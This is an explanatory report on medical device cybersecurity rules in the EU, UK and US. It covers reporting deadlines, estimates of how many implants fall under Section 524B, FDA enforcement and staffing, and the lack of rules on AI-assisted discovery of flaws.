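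Makers and hospitals have to report different events under different laws.

| EU law | What has to be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | A malfunction that seriously harmed a patient or might have done so | 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious harm, or 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| NIS2 directive | An incident that significantly disrupts an organisation's services | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month |
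| Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes medical devices | A flaw that attackers are exploiting | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available |

If a researcher finds a flaw in a pacemaker and nobody has exploited it, the maker may not have to report it under any of these rules. But the maker must report a correction made to reduce a risk of death or serious harm, normally before starting the correction.

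The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because EU lawmakers judged that the device rules already covered security throughout a product's life and had their own approval procedure, so including them would have made manufacturers satisfy two overlapping systems. But the Act is stricter in some respects. Since September 2026, a company that sells an ordinary fitness watch has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. A pacemaker manufacturer could have up to 15 days if nobody had been hurt yet. From December 2027, the watch company will also have to keep a list of the software components in the watch, known as an SBOM.

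The NIS2 directive applies to organisations rather than products. Medium-sized and large hospitals and device makers have to manage security risks, keep backups, check their suppliers and handle flaws in their systems. The most important organisations can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A European device maker could have to report an intrusion like the one at Boston Scientific if it seriously disrupted the maker's services, even if every implant kept working. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline.

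In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the device rules, mainly to make them simpler and cheaper to follow. The proposal would add explicit cybersecurity requirements and make manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting, which would close much of the gap with the Cyber Resilience Act. It would also extend the ordinary deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the proposal, and they do not appear to have adopted it as of early December 2026.

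Until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, the EU also lets makers keep selling many products certified under earlier rules, provided they do not significantly change the design. EU guidance does not treat a security update as a significant change, so makers can patch these products without losing that permission. This avoids the disincentive in the American law.

### The United Kingdom

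Great Britain still regulates devices under rules from 2002, which are based on older EU directives and hardly mention cybersecurity. It also accepts many devices certified under EU rules, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law directly. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Britain's 2022 law on the security of connected consumer products bans easily guessed default passwords and makes companies publish how long they will supply security updates, but it excludes most medical devices. As in the EU, the security rules are therefore more explicit for a household camera than for an insulin pump.

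### How many implants do the new rules reach?

No public register shows how many of the implants in use were reviewed under Section 524B. As a rough estimate, if every implant lasted ten years and surgeons implanted the same number each year, 37% of those in use in early December 2026 would have been implanted after the law took effect 3.7 years earlier.

Deaths raise that share, because patients with older implants have had more years in which to die. If the same fraction *m* of patients dies each year, *t* is the number of years since the law began and *L* is the life of the battery, then:

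*share implanted since the law began = (1 − e^(−m × t)) ÷ (1 − e^(−m × L))*

Here *e* is about 2.718. If 8% of patients die each year, which is plausible for an elderly group, the share is about 47%. This is an upper limit, because surgeons kept using older models after March 2023. Makers first had to submit new applications and wait for approval, and hospitals kept buying models approved earlier.

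If the first devices reviewed under the law reached patients in January 2024 and their share of new implants then rose steadily, the result depends mostly on what that share was in December 2026.

| Which implants count | Share of those in use |
|---|---|
| All since 29 March 2023, ignoring deaths | 37% |
| All since 29 March 2023, with 8% of patients dying each year | 47% |
| All since January 2024, with the same death rate | 38% |
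| New designs only, rising from none of new implants to all of them | 20% |
| New designs only, rising from none of new implants to half | 10% |

The lowest figure seems the most realistic estimate of the share of implants designed with the law in mind, because pacemakers take years to develop. The 38% is closer to the share whose makers have had to give the FDA at least a plan and an SBOM. Makers of pacemakers and ICDs often apply for small changes, and each application brings an older model under Section 524B, but the plan does not make an older implant's radio check commands.

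ICDs wear out sooner, so with a seven-year battery the lowest figure rises from 10% to 13%. For hospital equipment that stays in use for 15 years, steady purchasing would put the upper limit at about 25%. The death rate and the growth in sales of new designs are guesses, but under all these assumptions more than half of the implants in use predate the law.

### Enforcement so far

The FDA does not normally publish refused applications or its *deficiency letters*, in which it tells a maker what an application lacks. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often security problems have kept a device off the market. The threat of refusal may work well without any public evidence of it, since a maker that receives a letter can fix the problem and try again.

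Enforcement after a device is sold is easier to see. Medcrypt's *From QMSR to the EU CRA* reports that in the first half of 2026 the FDA issued its first public warning letter that explicitly cited a failure to handle a security flaw. Medcrypt sells security services to device makers, so it benefits if they fear enforcement. Whether that letter was the first depends on what counts, because in October 2025 the FDA had already criticised Contec's recall of its flawed monitors.

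The largest known penalty came under a different law, the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that deceive the government to get paid. In July 2025, the genetic sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case under the act. The law lets a whistleblower start such a case and share the proceeds. Here a former Illumina manager alleged that the company had sold sequencing machines to federal agencies while ignoring known security flaws. Illumina denied the allegations. The Justice Department argued that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine.

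Morgan Lewis notes that neither the complaint nor the settlement relied on Section 524B. They relied on the FDA's older quality rules, which also apply to devices approved before 2023, so this approach could reach some of the products that the newer law misses. Medicare pays for many pacemaker operations, so a similar case about implants is conceivable, but the link between a maker's statements and the government's payment would be less direct than when an agency buys a machine itself. The settlement was about 0.2% of Illumina's yearly revenue, which is unlikely to deter a large maker. The whistleblower's share of about $1.9 million may have more effect, because it gives employees who know of a neglected flaw a strong reason to report it.

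### Who reviews the applications

Section 524B gave the FDA more to review shortly before the agency lost many of its staff. In February 2025 the government fired many recently hired FDA employees. An observer quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, had heard that the device centre was hit hardest. Layoffs followed in April, and experienced staff kept retiring or taking other jobs after that. Former employees told MedTech Dive that those who stayed had heavy workloads and little support.

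The effect on reviews is disputed. RAPS quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar as saying that the FDA approved only nine Class III devices in the first quarter of 2025, a ten-year low. The centre's director, Michelle Tarver, replied in effect that it was on course to meet 15 of the 16 performance goals it had agreed with industry. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Tarver*, reported a similar assurance that October. Both accounts could be accurate. A quarterly count as small as nine can vary by chance, and most of the goals measure how quickly the centre decides, not how carefully reviewers read a threat model.

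By October 2026 the centre was hiring again, according to RAPS's *Tarver*. The following month, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported more than 1,000 vacancies across the agency. None of these reports gives the number of security specialists, which matters more here than the total. A new reviewer can check that an application includes an SBOM, but it takes experience to notice that a programmer and a home monitor share a component that would let one attack reach both.

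### Do any rules address AI-assisted discovery?

As of early December 2026, no device rule in the United States, the EU or Britain appears to deal specifically with AI that finds security flaws. The body of the FDA's February guidance mentions AI only as something a device may contain. The FDA issued that guidance under a procedure for minor changes (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*, 2026) and updated its references to the agency's quality rules (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). Most of the advice therefore dates from June 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company access to Mythos Preview.

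The FDA's current plans for AI address devices that contain AI, rather than the use of AI to find security flaws in devices. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to regulate devices that contain generative AI (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for the following twelve months include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots. A maker could follow all the resulting guidance and still sell a pump without AI whose firmware an attacker could quickly search for flaws using AI.

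Some of the FDA's general advice does apply to flaws found with AI. The agency warns that if a tester can exploit a flaw before a device goes on sale, the flaw will probably become easier for attackers to exploit as the device ages. It also tells makers to revise their threat models when new threats appear. A conscientious maker could read this as an instruction to search its own firmware with the latest AI models, but another could run the same tests as in 2024 and argue that it had followed the guidance.

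The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the problem. Its introductory text lists help with finding and exploiting software flaws among the possible dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of these models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, to assess and reduce such risks, but this duty does not cover how a pacemaker manufacturer should respond once the models exist.

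EU law could also limit how makers use AI to secure their devices. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) argues that companies that build security software with language models may fail to meet EU obligations, partly because the origin of the code is hard to trace. The paper also calls such models unfit for all but simple programming, but it cites studies of early coding assistants, which current models have far surpassed. The concern about tracing still applies, because a maker that releases an AI-written patch has to show a notified body why each change is there and how it tested the result.

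### The case against stricter duties

Makers have reasonable objections to longer lists of requirements. Time spent on security documents delays better pumps and pacemakers, and nobody has shown that an attack on an implant has hurt a patient. A rule that names particular protections may be outdated before a device designed under it reaches the market. Extra protection in an implant can also use battery power or lock out a doctor in an emergency.

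Small companies have the most difficulty meeting the cost. *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026* (Law, 2025) quotes the insurance broker Justin Kozak, who says they have less money than larger rivals and are at greater risk of failing to meet the FDA's requirements. If some of them stopped making devices, patients would have fewer to choose from, and more products might be left without a manufacturer, as the Argus II was.

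The best reply to concerns about the burden on makers is that when a maker saves money on security design, hospitals later pay to isolate its pumps, and patients may need an extra procedure. Only the maker can remove a flaw before sale, and Kozak agrees that doing so during programming costs far less than doing it afterwards. The burden also doesn't have to be the same for every maker, since the FDA accepts a much shorter security file for a simple thermometer than for a networked device.

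Cybersecurity spending is also modest for the industry as a whole. Law cites a GlobalData estimate that device companies spent $631 million on cybersecurity in 2022 and would spend about $1.2 billion in 2027. Worldwide sales of medical devices exceed $500 billion a year, so even the higher figure is less than 0.25% of sales. The share may be much larger for a company with one product and twenty employees. Regulators could help such companies with free testing tools and earlier advice, which would put patients at less risk than exempting small makers from the rules.

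The law may lead makers to produce better documents without making safer devices. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of the flaws in devices approved before and after March 2023. AI makes such a study much more practical, because researchers could run the same search on the firmware of both groups. The FDA could arrange the study with makers' cooperation and publish only the totals, so attackers would learn nothing about any one device.
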